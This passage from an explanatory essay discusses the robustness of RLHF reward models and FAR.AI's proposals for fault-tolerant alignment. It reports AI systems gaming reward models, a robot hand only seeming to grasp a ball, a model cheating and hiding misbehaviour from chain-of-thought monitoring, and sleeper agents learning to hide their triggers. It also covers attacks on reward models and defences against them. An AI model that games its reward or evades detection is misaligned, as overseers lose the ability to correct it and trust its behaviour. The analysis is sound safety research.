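For those tasks, the best reply to FAR.AI is that developers can keep asking people to judge the system's current behaviour and update the reward model before training continues. The reward model then only has to be right about behaviour close to that, and doesn't have to withstand an unlimited search for ways to fool it. On this view, a reward model that is easy to fool simply needs more human feedback. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to use that feedback more efficiently, and RLHF has worked well enough for them to use it widely.

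Gao and colleagues estimated how much such updates could help. If developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning among k successive reward models, the final gain rises by

β × d × log k.

Using ten reward models instead of one would add about 2.3βd, and going from ten to twenty would add only about 0.7βd more. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that each stage of training moves the system an equal distance. It also covers only the part of the problem that β describes, and updates do not remove the ordinary noise in people's judgments.

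FAR.AI agreed that regular updates were a major advantage if people noticed exploits in time. It feared that a system might exploit the reward model faster than people could correct it, or learn to fool the people as well. In an early experiment, a robot hand learned to satisfy human judges by only appearing to grasp a ball. A reward model that accurately predicted their judgments would have made the same mistake. Feedback may also become harder to get as the need for it grows, because a system that has to outperform every human example will probably need much more training on scores, and people will find its work harder to judge.

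It is less clear how much a temporary exploit matters. If training briefly rewards answers with no punctuation, the company gets a worse product and soon notices. If training rewards deception, a later correction might remove it or might only teach the system to hide it better. The sleeper-agent experiments make the second outcome plausible, because adversarial training in those experiments taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. But most known exploits of reward models are harmless, and the step from harmless exploits to dangerous ones is the weakest part of the case that reward-model robustness prevents catastrophes.

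### Building around supervisors that can be fooled

FAR.AI was more interested in a different response, which it called fault-tolerant alignment. This means designing the training and checking of an AI system to work even when some of the models involved are exploitable. FAR.AI compared robustness research to fixing security flaws in programs, and fault tolerance to limiting what a flawed program is allowed to do. It thought fault tolerance was plausibly tractable and far more neglected than robustness.

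Some of its proposals would keep the main system away from its supervisors. One is that developers should not let the main system query an auditing tool, or use the tool's results to adjust training, unless they need the tool for training. In a current example, METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The model cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but it was open enough about this for OpenAI to notice. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

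Developers can also use several supervisors that work in different ways, so that one exploit is unlikely to fool them all. Averaging a group of similar reward models slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it in earlier experiments reviewed in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). FAR.AI had expected this, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others. It was more hopeful about combining different methods, such as searching for bad behaviour and examining a model's internal workings.

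Another proposal, from FAR.AI, is to return the main system periodically to an earlier saved version and train it again with the latest supervisor. Suppose a system has learned to exploit a reward model by the tenth week, and people then correct the reward model. Ordinary training would continue with a system that has already practised the exploit. Under the proposal, developers would instead go back to the first week's version, and the new system would never receive a reward for that exploit. A large difference between the two systems would also be a sign that something had gone wrong the first time. The obvious drawback is that developers would have to repeat the training.

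Fault tolerance also means accepting some mistakes. FAR.AI imagined a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. Stickers on road signs can fool its reward model into giving 3 points for circling the block. Someone who put up the stickers could waste the passenger's time, but not kill anyone. By the same reasoning, an exploitable main system may be tolerable if its aims are good and nobody can trick it into the few actions that would be disastrous. Its overseers might even benefit from being able to trick it, for instance into revealing something it had hidden from them. But they would have to know which actions are disastrous, and the supervisors guarding against those actions would still need to be robust, so FAR.AI's approach only reduces the number of parts that must withstand attack.

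### What adversarial-example research has contributed

The usual protection against reward hacking is to limit how far training may move a model from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues call a limit of this kind the "consensus recipe", and their formula suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The limit resembles ε, the bound on perturbation size in earlier robustness research. Developers can enforce it because they control their own training, whereas real attackers had no reason to stay within ε.

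However, the limit did not come from research on adversarial examples, and it is far from a complete solution. Gao and colleagues found that penalising distance from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that reward hacking still occurs under such penalties.

Adversarial training is the most direct contribution. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, built a version of the adversarial reward function that Amodei and his co-authors had proposed in 2016. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored well and another scored badly. Such answers were usually poor. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. In a separate test, the new attack succeeded every time,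 while two older attacks for text classifiers succeeded 19% and 0% of the time. So the general idea from earlier research was more useful here than its specific attacks.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, labelled as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, though that alone is weak evidence, as the history of broken image defences shows. They also found that RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The RLHF run is a more relevant test than most defences of image classifiers faced, because it put the reward model up against the same kind of training process that developers need to defend against.

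*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit. Language models trained with them stayed closer to their starting point and gave answers that did better in comparisons judged by another language model, which may share weaknesses with the reward models. Both sets of results come from experiments, and there is no clear public evidence that a leading AI company relies on adversarially trained reward models for its commercial systems.
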